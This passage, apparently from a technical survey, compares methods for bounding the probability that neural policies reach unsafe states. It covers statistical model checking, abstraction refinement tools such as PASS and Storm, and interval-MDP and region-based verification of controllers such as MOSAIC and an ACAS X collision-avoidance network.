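If a chain is too large to store, a builder can also leave out its least likely parts. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) does this for networks that generate a sequence, such as a list of manufacturing steps, one symbol at a time. The program calls the network after each symbol and normally drops any next symbol with a probability below 0.5% and any sequence with a total probability below 10⁻⁴. It sends the dropped probability to a special end state. The true probability of an outcome then lies between its probability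 in the chain and that probability plus the total dropped. If this interval is too wide, the program goes back to the branches where it dropped the most probability.

The same method could give lower and upper bounds for a neural policy without a solver for networks. It should work well if a few likely runs account for nearly all the probability. It would do badly on long runs where an accident is possible at every step, because the branches multiply and most of the probability ends up in branches that are each too unlikely to keep. Merging branches that reach the same state would help if the program could store those states.

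### Estimating the probability from random runs

A statistical model checker avoids the storage problem by simulating runs. At each step, it calls the network for an action and samples an outcome, stopping when the run is unsafe or can no longer become unsafe. After many runs, it reports the fraction that were unsafe, with a margin of error. It needs to keep only the current state in memory, so the size of the state space hardly matters.

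In 2020, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues introduced deep statistical model checking, which applies statistical model checking to neural policies. They connected networks trained on Racetrack to the statistical model checker in the Modest toolset and estimated how a trained policy performs from different positions on the track. MoGym, a tool from 2022, combines such checks with training on the same formal model. Hermanns and Hoffmann worked on both projects and on the 2026 comparison. When they encoded networks for Modest, a way to call networks from it already existed.

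The number of runs depends on two choices. The margin ε is the largest acceptable difference between the estimate and the true probability, and δ is the acceptable chance that the difference is larger than that. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give the standard formula, which follows from a result that Okamoto proved in 1959:

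n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs after rounding up. This number doesn't depend on the number of states or on the network. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

Budde and colleagues instead recommend Clopper and Pearson's method, which calculates the interval directly from the binomial distribution. For the same margin and confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, with the worst case being a true probability of one half. The interval is much narrower near 0 or 1. In the block example, about 516 of 18,445 runs would be unsafe. Okamoto's interval would be about [0.018, 0.038], and Clopper and Pearson's would be around a quarter as wide. Either interval would be enough to accept the policy at a threshold of 0.05.

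Many tools use methods that are wrong more often than their stated error rate. Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that let the user set the margin and found that only two used a method with a proven guarantee by default. The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, is especially unreliable for rare failures. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 runs and a tool simulates 1,000. About 90% of the time, none of the simulated runs will fail. The standard error is then zero, so the interval is [0, 0] and excludes the true value.

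Recalculating the interval after every run and stopping as soon as it looks narrow enough can also invalidate the result, because the tool will stop too often on misleading samples. The updated version of Modest's statistical model checker uses the Clopper-Pearson method and calculates the number of runs in advance.

It can be difficult to decide when a run is over if the property has no time limit. In the block example, a policy that stops stays in a single state, which a simulator can easily detect. But a policy might also move safely between two states forever. To detect such cycles in general, a simulator has to store the states it has visited, which reintroduces the memory problem. Budde and colleagues assume that every run ends in a single repeating state, as runs do in most standard benchmarks, but trained policies may not satisfy this assumption. If the simulator stops after a fixed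 number of steps and counts the run as safe, it estimates only the probability of becoming unsafe within that many steps, which may be lower than the probability of ever becoming unsafe.

### How many runs a very low bound takes

An engineer may want to show that a policy fails at most once in a million runs. With a margin of one in a million, the formula requires 1.8 trillion runs, but if no run fails, far fewer are enough.

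If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in a million or more, this chance would be at most 5% once n reached ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶), or about 3 million. So after 3 million runs without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes 6.9 million runs. A bound of one in a thousand takes only 2,995 runs at 95% confidence.

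If each run has 30 decisions and each decision takes ten microseconds, 3 million runs take 15 minutes. At COOL-MC's faster speed of 450 decisions per second, the same runs would take more than two days.

The policy has to be considerably safer than the bound for this to work. A policy that fails once in two million runs satisfies the bound but has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without failing, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74% chance. After a failure, the engineer would need more runs to support the same claim, and would need to have fixed the plan for adding them in advance to keep the stated confidence.

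These numbers compare well with PPA's, whose lowest upper bound in the 32 runs in 2026 was 0.19. For a policy with one start state and no open choices, a few thousand simulated runs can support a bound far below any that PPA has yet proved in a random system. Unlike a proved bound, this one has a small chance of being wrong.

### Why plain sampling misses the worst case

A simulator has to pick an option whenever the policy and chance leave a choice open. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues turned systems with open choices into random ones by picking uniformly among the options. This is reasonable for testing statistical methods, but it doesn't measure the unsafety probability.

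The robot arm's two grippers have drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2. If the simulator picks a gripper at random for each move, the average drop rate is 0.15 and the probability of two or more drops in three moves is 0.061. The worst-case probability is 0.104. With a threshold of 0.08, simulation would therefore lead to accepting an unsafe policy with high statistical confidence, and more runs would increase that confidence.

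The error can be far larger. Suppose a system becomes unsafe only if the adversary makes the right choice between two options ten times in a row. The unsafety probability is 1, but random choices succeed once in 1,024 runs. With thirty such choices, they succeed about once in a billion, and the simulator would almost certainly never reach an unsafe state.

A tool could fix an adversary, simulate runs under it, and then try others. But with two options in each of k states, there are 2ᵏ adversaries, even if each always makes the same choice in the same state. The worst adversary tried gives only a lower bound on the unsafety probability, because an untried one may be worse.

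Start states cause the same difficulty. Drawing them at random, as in the bridge study, produces an average that one dangerous start among millions would barely affect. Testing each start separately takes more runs, and each estimate also needs a smaller δ to keep the chance of any error among them at 5%. For the 202 start states with six blocks in the 2022 tests, the formula gives 44,986 runs each, or about 9 million in total, which is feasible, at least without open choices. For the 11.7 million start states in Transport, it gives nearly 100,000 runs each and more than a trillion in total. At ten microseconds per decision, the runs would take over four months even if each ended after one decision.

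Model checking and PPA avoid this by solving for a maximum, so their upper bounds hold for every start state and every adversary.

### Testing whether a proved bound is tight

Sampling can still help a user interpret a proved bound. The unsafety probability is a maximum over start states and adversaries, so the probability for any one start state and adversary can't exceed it. The lower end of a sampled interval is therefore a lower bound on the unsafety probability, at the stated confidence. If this lower bound is close to the proved upper bound, further refinement can't tighten the upper bound much.

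In the block example, the abstraction that separates the moves but doesn't count single drops gives a proved upper bound of 0.271. A sample of 18,445 runs would give an interval of roughly 0.018 to 0.038. Because the example has only one start state and no open choice, the user would know that the proved bound is at least about seven times too high and that refinement is worth continuing.

Simulation could be most useful where PPA gets stuck listing paths, as it did for the filtered four-block policy, which ended with the interval [0.19, 1]. The number of runs simulation needs doesn't depend on the number of paths. From a single start state, 18,445 runs would estimate the probability to within 0.01.

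If the estimate were close to 1, the user could stop trying to improve the upper bound. If it were close to 0.2, the upper bound might be loose, or the simulation might have used a harmless start state or adversary. PPA can help the user choose better ones, since its analysis of a counterexample produces a start state with a high total probability and an adversary for the abstraction. The user should choose them before drawing the final sample, because picking the highest of many estimates afterwards would make the lower bound too high unless each estimate used a smaller δ.

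A sample can also reveal mistakes in the verifier. If the lower end of the interval is above a proved upper bound, then either the sample was unlucky or one of the programs or the model contains an error. The user can make bad luck very unlikely with a moderate increase in runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing the chance of a wrong interval from 5% to one in a million raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 72,544.

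## Abstraction refinement against model checkers on systems without neural networks

PPA groups states and uses a solver made for neural networks. Experiments on systems without neural networks show how much grouping can achieve by itself. Most of these systems are communication protocols, in which devices make random choices and messages sometimes get lost.

### PASS against PRISM

Hermanns and colleagues implemented their 2008 method in a tool called PASS. PASS reads programs in a language similar to PRISM's and computes the groups directly from the program text, so it never builds the full model. They compared it with PRISM under a two-hour time limit on a PC with 1.5 GB of memory.

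In the wireless protocol, a station whose message collides with another waits a random time before trying again. Each collision raises the station's backoff counter, which lengthens the possible wait. The property is the maximum probability that either station's counter reaches k. CSMA/CD is a similar protocol for wired networks. The file-transfer protocol sends a file in chunks and resends a lost chunk up to a fixed number of times.

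| Model and property | Setting | States | PRISM, seconds | Groups | PASS, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless, counter reaches 3 | counter up to 5 | 5.2 million | 93 | 34,000 | 72 |
| Wireless, counter reaches 3 | counter up to 6 | 12.6 million | 302 | 34,000 | 88 |
| Wireless, counter reaches 6 | counter up to 6 | 12.6 million | 2,024 | 771,000 | 306 |
| Wireless, counter reaches 6 | the same, longer packets | – | over 7,200 | 771,000 | 311 |
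| CSMA/CD, both stations deliver | counter up to 4 | 124,000 | 56 | 6,000 | 38 |
| File transfer, no success reported | 16 chunks, 3 resends | 2,000 | 5.4 | 2,000 | 9 |
| File transfer, no success reported | 64 chunks, 5 resends | 10,000 | 26 | 10,000 | 91 |
| File transfer, nothing arrives | over 16 chunks, 5 resends | infinite | – | 700 | 5 |
| Sliding window, timeout | unlimited message numbers | infinite | – | 27,000 | 89 |

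The figure of 771,000 groups may be a misprint, because the paper lists only 113,000 transitions for them, too few to reach that many groups.

Raising the counter's maximum from 5 to 6 more than doubled the number of states and tripled PRISM's running time, but PASS needed no more groups. A run with a counter above 3 can still reach the target after a reset, but it doesn't contribute to the highest probability, so refinement didn't have to distinguish values above 3. Longer packets had the same effect, pushing PRISM over the time limit while adding five seconds to PASS's running time.

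PRISM was faster than PASS on the file-transfer property that the sender never reports success. The transfer can fail at any chunk, so the probability depends on how many chunks and resends remain. PASS therefore had to put almost every state in its own group. It also built and solved a series of coarser abstractions first, and on the largest file it took 3.5 times as long as PRISM.

For the same protocol, PASS could also bound the probability that the sender tries to send a chunk and the receiver gets nothing. This probability does not depend on the file's length, presumably because the sender gives up on the first chunk, so one five-second run covered every file of more than 16 chunks. An explicit engine would need a separate run for each length and could never cover them all.

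Abstraction can handle a variable with infinitely many values, as an extension of the block example shows. Suppose the model included a clock with no upper limit that advances with every action, including "stop". An explicit engine would list new states forever, but the abstraction from the earlier table would still have nine groups because none of its conditions involves the clock. If the unsafe condition depended on the clock in a complicated way, however, refinement might also continue forever.

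In 2008 PASS computed only upper bounds, but these agreed with PRISM's results on every finite model. PASS has several automatic modes, which start from different conditions, and the published times favour it by using the best mode for each problem. This hardly matters for the wireless protocol with longer packets, but it could account for the small differences on CSMA/CD.

### Solving a game to get both bounds

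The adversary in an abstraction makes the choices that the real system leaves open, and it also picks which state in the group the system is in. The second choice exists only because the abstraction has lost information.

Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, gave these choices to separate players. In each group, the abstraction player picks a member state, the system player picks one of that state's actions, and chance decides the outcome. To bound the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state, the tool solves the game twice. For the upper bound U, both players try to reach an unsafe state. For the lower bound L, the abstraction player tries to avoid it. In a group g that is not unsafe,

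U(g) = max over s in g, max over a, of Σ P(s, a, g′) · U(g′)

L(g) = min over s in g, max over a, of Σ P(s, a, g′) · L(g′),

where P(s, a, g′) is the probability that action a leads from state s into group g′. Both values are 1 in unsafe groups.

In the block example, the abstraction that separates the moves but doesn't count single drops gives an upper bound of 0.271. The lower bound is 0 because the abstraction player always picks a state with no drops so far, and one drop from there is harmless. Adding the condition d ≥ 1 removes the abstraction player's choice, and both bounds become 0.028.

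With two grippers, the example also shows why the players must be separate. When every state has its own group, the abstraction loses nothing, and the game gives the exact worst case, 0.104. With the same groups, a single player making all the choices would get 0.028 by minimising, which means always using the better gripper, and 0.104 by maximising. The interval [0.028, 0.104] would wrongly suggest a coarse abstraction, and no refinement could narrow it.

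The gap between U and L also shows where to refine. The tool splits groups in which the two bounds depend on different member states and doesn't need to list counterexample paths. *Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Software*, which applies the method to ordinary program code, names this as an advantage. *Towards Abstraction-based Probabilistic Program Analysis* also builds on the game method because it gives both bounds.

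The developers of PASS also adopted games. Hahn, Hermanns and colleagues report in *PASS* that the first version could compute effective upper bounds only, while the newer one returns an interval. Saarland University's *Case Studies* describe what changed on the 2008 problems. In CSMA/CD, the old version examined more paths as the counter's range grew, whereas the new one examines a single path per refinement. In the sliding-window protocol, the old version separated timer values unnecessarily, and the new one needed far fewer groups.

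PPA already computes U, but it gets its lower bounds from confirmed paths, and its longest Blocksworld runs got stuck confirming them. A game might provide a lower bound without the paths. If the adversary has no open choices, each state has only one transition, so the transitions that PPA finds would be nearly enough to compute L. With open choices, the solver would also have to determine which transitions belong to the same state, which would take more queries about the network. The lower bound might also stay at 0 for a long time, as it does in the block example until the abstraction counts single drops.

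### Small abstractions that took longer to solve

Kattenbelt and colleagues first tested the idea with groups chosen by hand. Their model of Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device picks an unused network address, has 838,905 states when there are eight existing devices and 64 addresses. The abstraction reduces these to 881 groups. It gives bounds of 8.12 and 8.30 seconds on the longest expected time to finish, and the exact value is 8.23. Adding addresses makes the model larger but doesn't change the number of groups.

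They then let the tool choose the groups, refining until the two bounds differed by less than 0.01%. The table shows the largest instance of each model.

| Model | States | Groups | Refinement, total seconds | Spent building abstractions | PRISM, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 855 | 3,300 | 3,287 | 270 |
| Wireless | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 4,625 | 4,300 | 90 |
| CSMA/CD | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 3,580 | 3,322 | 134 |
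| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 | 151 | 25 |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 34,133 | 21,837 | 14,956 |

The abstractions are up to 2,400 times smaller than the models, yet PRISM was 2 to 51 times as fast as the prototype. Much of the difference arises because the prototype has PRISM build the full model and then groups its states, so it cannot save the work of building the model. Kattenbelt and colleagues say that they aimed to test games as abstractions, and that the speed should come from building the groups directly from the program text.

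Their timings suggest that this would only partly close the gap. Of the ten instances they timed in detail, two of each model, refinement would have beaten PRISM on only five even if building the abstractions had taken no time. On FireWire, PRISM solved the full model in 25 seconds, while solving the games alone took 681 seconds. The tool had to solve a new game after each of about 200 refinements.

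PASS beat PRISM on the wireless protocol and this prototype did not, but the 2010 test used smaller models and a different property. In the first two rows of the 2008 table, the target stayed at 3 while the counter's range grew, so the extra values were irrelevant. In 2010, the target was always the counter's maximum, so each increase in the range added relevant values. The abstraction grew from 253 groups to 3,605 as the maximum rose from 2 to 5. Whether a variable can be ignored therefore depends on the property as well as the model.

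### Storm's abstraction engine

Storm has an engine that builds the game directly from a PRISM or JANI program. *A Storm is Coming* (Dehnert, 2017) describes it as one of only two Storm engines that don't need the full model in memory. The engine starts with the groups of states that the property defines, solves the game, and splits groups until the bounds are close enough.

The engine finds each group's transitions by using an SMT solver to list every solution to a formula. Hensel and colleagues report that this is often the most time-consuming part of the procedure, despite several optimisations. Building groups from the program text therefore saves some work but adds the work of solving these formulas. Storm's website recommends the engine for models that are "gigantic or infinite" and well structured.

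It is hard to say how well the engine performs, because none of the seven configurations that Hensel and colleagues ran on the 96 benchmark instances used abstraction refinement. Those benchmarks would have been a useful test, since tool developers chose them for a general competition and not to suit abstraction.

One of the seven configurations does merge states, by bisimulation minimisation. It merges only states that behave identically, so checking the smaller model gives the exact answer without refinement. In the block example with ten irrelevant facts, it would reduce 9,216 states to nine or fewer. Storm can do this on a decision diagram before it stores any states individually. This configuration solved 59 of the 96 instances, fewer than the default engine, but it was the fastest, or within 1% of the fastest, on 14.

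Abstraction refinement can merge more states than bisimulation, because it can group states that behave differently if the difference doesn't affect the answer. In the wireless protocol, counter values of 4 and 5 lead to different waiting times, so bisimulation would probably keep them separate. But if a model's redundancy consists of exact copies, an ordinary model checker can remove it without refinement.

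### Models with repeated subtasks

*Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) presents a method that saves work by analysing similar parts of a model together while keeping all the states separate. It applies to systems that repeat a subtask under varying conditions, such as a robot that inspects many rooms.

In the introductory example, a program sends a token three times over an unreliable channel. Each delivery needs two successful transmissions, one for the token and one for the acknowledgement. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a delivery takes 2/p attempts on average. The value of p starts at 0.5 and is multiplied by either 0.8 or 1.25, with equal probability, after each delivery.

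Enumeration finds the expected total by analysing the subtask separately for each possible p, then putting the results into a small top-level model. This gives 12.3 attempts. The refinement method starts with the whole range of p, from 0.32 to 0.78. Across that range, a delivery takes between 2.56 and 6.25 attempts on average, so three take between 7.68 and 18.75. To narrow these bounds, the method splits the range and analyses each part. It prioritises subtasks that have wide bounds and that the system is likely to perform often.

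Junges and Spaan tested both methods on 15 problems with roughly 10⁷ to 10⁹ states, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Enumeration found the exact solution to every problem in less than 13 minutes. Refinement was faster on all 15 problems when it could stop once the lower bound reached 50% of the upper bound, on 13 when the threshold was 90%, and on 11 when it was 95%. For one problem with 126,337 different subtasks, enumeration took 519 seconds, while refinement took 5 seconds at the 50% threshold, 46 at 90% and 394 at 95%.

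The advantage of refinement thus shrinks as the user asks for more precision. This also helps explain the 2010 results, where the bounds had to agree to within 0.01%.

Junges and Spaan did not time an ordinary model checker on the same problems. They argue that models with 10⁸ states are at the limit of what fits in 8 GB, and that decision diagrams would not compress them well because each subtask is slightly different. This is plausible, but they measured the speed-up only against their own enumeration, which already exploits the repeated subtasks. The method also requires that the best way to perform a subtask not depend on the rest of the system, which rules out a policy that saves fuel in one room for use in the next.

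### Implications for the planning problems

The planning benchmarks contain both kinds of model. The cost counters in Blocksworld, like the higher backoff values in the wireless protocol, multiply the number of states but often make no difference to safety. Grouping states would therefore probably have helped on Blocksworld even with a much simpler kind of policy. Racetrack resembles the file transfer, because PPA proved nothing there until every state had its own group.

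But grouping is not enough when a model contains an encoded network. Storm's abstraction engine solved none of the 32 problems in 2026, probably because the encoding turns every neuron into a variable that can affect the next action. A general abstraction engine then needs conditions on the neurons as well as the blocks, so a model with few relevant distinctions becomes one with many. PPA keeps the neurons out of the state and needs conditions only on the original variables.

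## Neural controllers with continuous states, where a model checker solves the abstraction

For neural controllers of physical systems, abstraction and model checking are usually two stages of one method, whereas for planning problems and protocols they are alternative ways to do the same task. Angles, speeds and distances can take any real value, so a model checker can't list the states. A verifier first divides the states into finitely many regions and determines which actions the network can output in each one. A model checker, or a program that runs the same value iteration, then computes the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state in the resulting finite model.

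### From one start state to a range

Suppose a cart moves along a rail, and x is its position in metres. The rail ends at x = 8, so every state with x ≥ 8 is unsafe. The action "advance" adds 2 to x, and "retreat" subtracts 1. The network picks "advance" when x is below 5 and "retreat" otherwise. With probability 0.2, the motor sticks and carries out the chosen action twice.

A model checker could handle a single start state, such as x = 4. Each step has two outcomes, so seven steps lead to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that solving a finite Markov chain would give the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps from one start state. A tool that calls the network, as COOL-MC does, could build that chain.

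But an engineer usually wants a bound for a range of start states, such as every x between 3.5 and 6. That range contains infinitely many states, each with its own chain, so the verifier has to handle many of them at once.

### Random faults and interval regions

Bacci and Parker's algorithm, MOSAIC, uses boxes as regions, with one interval for each state variable. To find where the network picks a given action, it adds a layer whose output is negative if the network picks that action and positive if it doesn't. It then computes bounds on this output over the box. If both bounds have the same sign, the network picks the action either everywhere in the box or nowhere in it. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on each half, down to a minimum size.

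In the cart example, the region from 4 to 6 splits at x = 5. From the lower part, the cart advances and lands between 6 and 7 with probability 0.8, or beyond the end of the rail with probability 0.2. From the upper part, it retreats and lands between 4 and 5 with probability 0.8, or between 3 and 4 with probability 0.2. The abstraction gives the region one choice for each part and lets an adversary pick. The result is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a model that combines choices with probabilities. PRISM then computes the highest probability of failure within the time limit.

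This probability is an upper bound. If a start region runs from 3.5 to 4.5, for instance, a stuck motor moves the cart to somewhere between 7.5 and 8.5. MOSAIC treats that whole landing region as unsafe because part of it is, so the bound after one step is 0.2 for every start in the region. Splitting the start region at x = 4 lowers the one-step bound for the lower half to 0. MOSAIC refines the model by splitting start regions whose bounds are too high and rebuilding it from the smaller pieces.

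Unlike PPA, MOSAIC doesn't check whether the real system can follow the paths that produce a high upper bound, and it computes no lower bound, so the user can't tell whether an upper bound of 0.9 is due to a dangerous policy or to coarse regions.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems in which a controller must keep a pole upright. In the pendulum problem, the controller turns the pole about a fixed pivot, and in the cartpole problem, it moves a cart beneath the pole. The controllers were neural networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and each action had a 0.2 probability of running twice.

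| Problem | State variables | Time limit, steps | Regions in the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 7 | up to 160,000, then 225,000 after 50 refinements | about 50 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 7 | up to 75,000 | about 30 |

MOSAIC proved an upper bound of 0 for part of the pendulum's start region and bounds close to 0 for large parts of the cartpole's. The cartpole guarantee covers only seven steps, which is 0.14 seconds of balancing if the cartpole kept its standard time step of 0.02 seconds.

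### Policies that choose at random

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker turned to policies where the network outputs a probability for each action. An ordinary MDP needs a single probability for each transition, but the network's outputs vary between states in the same region, so no single value is right for all of them.

They therefore used an interval Markov decision process, which stores a lower and an upper bound on each transition's probability. The adversary chooses a part of the region and then any probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. If V_k(r) is the resulting upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps from region r, then for regions that are not unsafe

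V_k(r) = max over j, max over p, of Σ p(r′) · V_{k−1}(r′),

where j is the chosen part of r, and p(r′) is the probability of moving to region r′.

Suppose the cart's motor no longer sticks, but its policy is random. For positions between 4 and 5, the network picks "advance" with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and "retreat" with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. "Advance" leads to the region from 6 to 7 and "retreat" to the region from 3 to 4. Suppose the upper bounds for those two regions are 0.5 and 0.1. The adversary must assign at least 0.6 to the first transition and 0.3 to the second. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the more dangerous one, so the bound is

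0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

Choosing the most favourable probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The difference shows how much the width of the interval matters. The method provides only upper bounds, so 0.34 is not a lower bound on the real probability. The adversary still picks the worst part of every region, including parts that no real run reaches.

Bacci and Parker found the intervals using mixed-integer linear programming, which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent which of a ReLU's two cases applies. With two actions, the probability of "advance" is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is its score minus the other action's score. If the solver finds that z lies between 0.41 and 0.85 in the region, the probability lies between about 0.60 and 0.70.

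When an interval is too wide, the tool splits the region. It samples the network at points in the region and looks for a cut that separates those with high action probabilities from those with low ones. The solver then computes new intervals for both pieces, so an unrepresentative sample can lead to a poor cut but can't make the bound wrong.

The 2022 method also replaces boxes with template polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces whose directions the user fixes in advance. Suppose position x and speed v both start between 0 and 1, and each step adds v to x. After one step, x lies between 0 and 2, but it can be 2 only if v is 1. Half the area of a box around these states would be filled by impossible states, such as x = 2 with v = 0. A template with diagonal faces can also limit x − v to between 0 and 1, which excludes all of them. The extra faces make each region harder to compute,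 but the bound then depends less on states that cannot occur.

Bacci and Parker used these techniques to compute bounds for time limits of 6 to 20 steps, compared with 7 in 2020. Much of the method is needed only because the states are continuous. In a discrete system, a program can call a probabilistic policy at each state and read off exact probabilities, as Gross and Spieker did with Storm.

### A collision-avoidance network, region by region

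MOSAIC builds its regions forward from the initial states, so their number tends to grow with every step. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the entire state space into cells and uses the same cells at every step, which made it possible to analyse runs of 40 steps.

Their networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that look up their advice in a very large table. A neural network can replace the table and use a thousandth of the storage. Each of the nine possible previous advisories has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The inputs to each network are the other aircraft's relative altitude, both vertical speeds, and the time until the aircraft are less than 500 feet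 apart horizontally. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when that time reaches zero.

The model includes random behaviour by both aircraft. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot responds to each advisory one second late and, after an advisory to manoeuvre, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

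For each cell c, a network verifier called ReluVal finds the set A(c) of advisories that the network might give somewhere in the cell. The upper bound for a cell that doesn't overlap the unsafe states is then

V(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ p_i · max over c′ in C_i of V(c′),

where p_i is the probability of the i-th outcome of advisory a, and C_i contains every cell which that outcome can reach from c. Cells that overlap the unsafe states have a value of 1.

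The formula is looser than PPA's abstraction in one respect. It picks the worst landing cell for each outcome separately, even if no single state in c leads to all of those cells. PPA avoids this by testing all of an action's outcomes together.

Katz and colleagues used two kinds of splitting to tighten the bound. Before computing any probabilities, their program splits cells in which the network might give more than one advisory. It first runs the network at a cell's corners, and if the advisories differ, it can split the cell without calling ReluVal. This initial splitting took 656 seconds for the full model, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. During value iteration, the program also splits a cell if one outcome could land in cells with very different bounds.

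The table shows the effect in a simplified model where the other aircraft always starts by descending at 90 feet per second. The bound is the maximum over all cells with 40 seconds left.

| Cells split where | Number of cells | Seconds | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| the advisory varies | 340,000 | 157 | 1 |
| also, landing cells' bounds differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1 |
| also, they differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
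| also, they differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| also, advisories' bounds differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Most of the error in the bound came from uncertainty about where the aircraft would end up, so knowing exactly where the network changes its advice was not enough to make the bound useful. Reducing that error took many more cells. The last row adds a third more cells and takes four times as long, but it lowers the bound by only 12%. It still uses fewer cells than a uniform grid of the smallest cells, which would have needed 236 million.

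For the full model, the highest bound with 40 seconds left was 0.0605, and the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. The first division into cells took 11 minutes on a desktop processor, so nearly all of the ten days must have gone into value iteration and further splitting. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast, with the other aircraft about 660 feet below. When both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

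Katz and colleagues also applied ordinary model checking to the original lookup table and simulated the network. Both gave probabilities somewhat lower than the network's bound, with the danger concentrated in the same places, which suggests that the bound is fairly tight. Early in the project, the verification method also exposed an error in how they had generated the policy. The guarantee still depends on the model of how pilots respond, which they describe as conservative.

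### Training the network on regions

Verification is easier when the network treats every state in a region alike. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the continuous states into "decision units" and trains the network on these units instead of individual states.

If the cart's units were one metre long, every position between 4 and 5 would give the network the same input, so the network might pick "advance" with probability 0.65 throughout the unit. One call to the network would give this probability, replacing the optimisation that found the interval from 0.6 to 0.7. Some uncertainty would remain, because an action may carry the cart from one unit to parts of two others. Yang and colleagues therefore still build an MDP and compute upper bounds with a probabilistic model checker.

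They also reuse abstract states, which slows the model's growth over time. They report tighter upper bounds over longer periods, with less computation, than the previous state-of-the-art method. That method is presumably Bacci and Parker's from 2022, which addresses the same problem.

A policy trained on units can't respond to differences within a unit. *Trainify*, a 2022 framework by Jin, Tian and colleagues that uses counterexamples from verification to guide further training, notes that the size of the units involves a trade-off between the policy's performance and how easy it is to verify. However, *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) reports that controllers trained in a similar way on four classical control problems performed about as well as ordinary ones.

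A method that trains its own policy is hard to compare with one that receives a finished policy. Suppose the first proves a bound of 0.05 for its policy, and the second proves a bound of 0.2 for an ordinary network. The first policy may be safer, or the second bound may be looser. If simulation shows that the bound of 0.2 is nearly tight, most of the difference comes from the policies.

One fair test would give both tools the policy that was trained on regions. Bacci and Parker's method could accept it if the tool first split the states along the region boundaries, because the action probabilities are constant within each region. This would compare the verifiers, though only on a policy designed to suit one of them. Another test would compare training and verification together, with the same environment and computing budget, and report each policy's task performance alongside its safety bound.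 Without the performance figures, a policy that does nothing could appear best because of its bound. The networks made of logical formulas showed a similar trade-off between performance and ease of verification.

The second test is more relevant for an engineer who can retrain the controller, but an engineer who has to approve a supplier's controller can't use abstract training.

### What a time limit leaves out

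Bacci and Parker bound the probability of failure within k steps, whereas the planning benchmarks concern whether the policy ever becomes unsafe. A lower bound for k steps also holds for unlimited time, but an upper bound may not, because the probability of failure can be much higher over unlimited time. For example, if a policy keeps moving blocks forever, each move drops a block with probability 0.1, and one drop is unsafe, the probability of failure is 0.52 within seven moves and 1 over unlimited time.

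Katz and colleagues check whether a collision ever happens, with no explicit time limit. The time to the encounter falls by one second at each step, and a collision counts only when that time reaches zero. An encounter that begins with 40 seconds left is therefore over after 40 steps, so adding a 40-step limit would not change the answer. The same would be true of any system that must end by a known time.

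With an interval MDP, removing the time limit can make a bound useless. Suppose a cart waits in a region where each step has a 0.01 probability of failure and a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 of reaching a safe stop. In the worst case, the probability of a safe stop is 0.1, and the probability of ever failing is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. But if the verifier can only establish that the probability of a safe stop is between 0 and 0.2, the worst case is 0. The cart then never reaches a safe stop and eventually fails, so the bound is 1. Over ten steps, the two bounds differ much less, at 0.06 and 0.10.

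*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes two ways to build such models from data. The first assumes enough about the system to determine which transitions are possible before estimating their probabilities. With enough samples, the interval for every possible transition then excludes zero. The second relies on a limit to how quickly the system's behaviour can change between nearby states, and its intervals may include zero.

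A barrier certificate can also bound the probability of failure over unlimited time, without dividing the states into regions. It is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next while the system is safe. The probability of ever failing from a state s is then at most B(s). B can be a neural network, but a verifier has to prove that these conditions hold across the continuous state space.

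### Rewriting one kind of problem as the other

Vinzent and colleagues left these tools out of the 2026 experiment because the problems differ in several ways.

| Study | States | Source of randomness | Time limit | Start states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | continuous | faults in carrying out actions | 7 steps | boxes |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | continuous | the policy's choice | 6 to 20 steps | a region |
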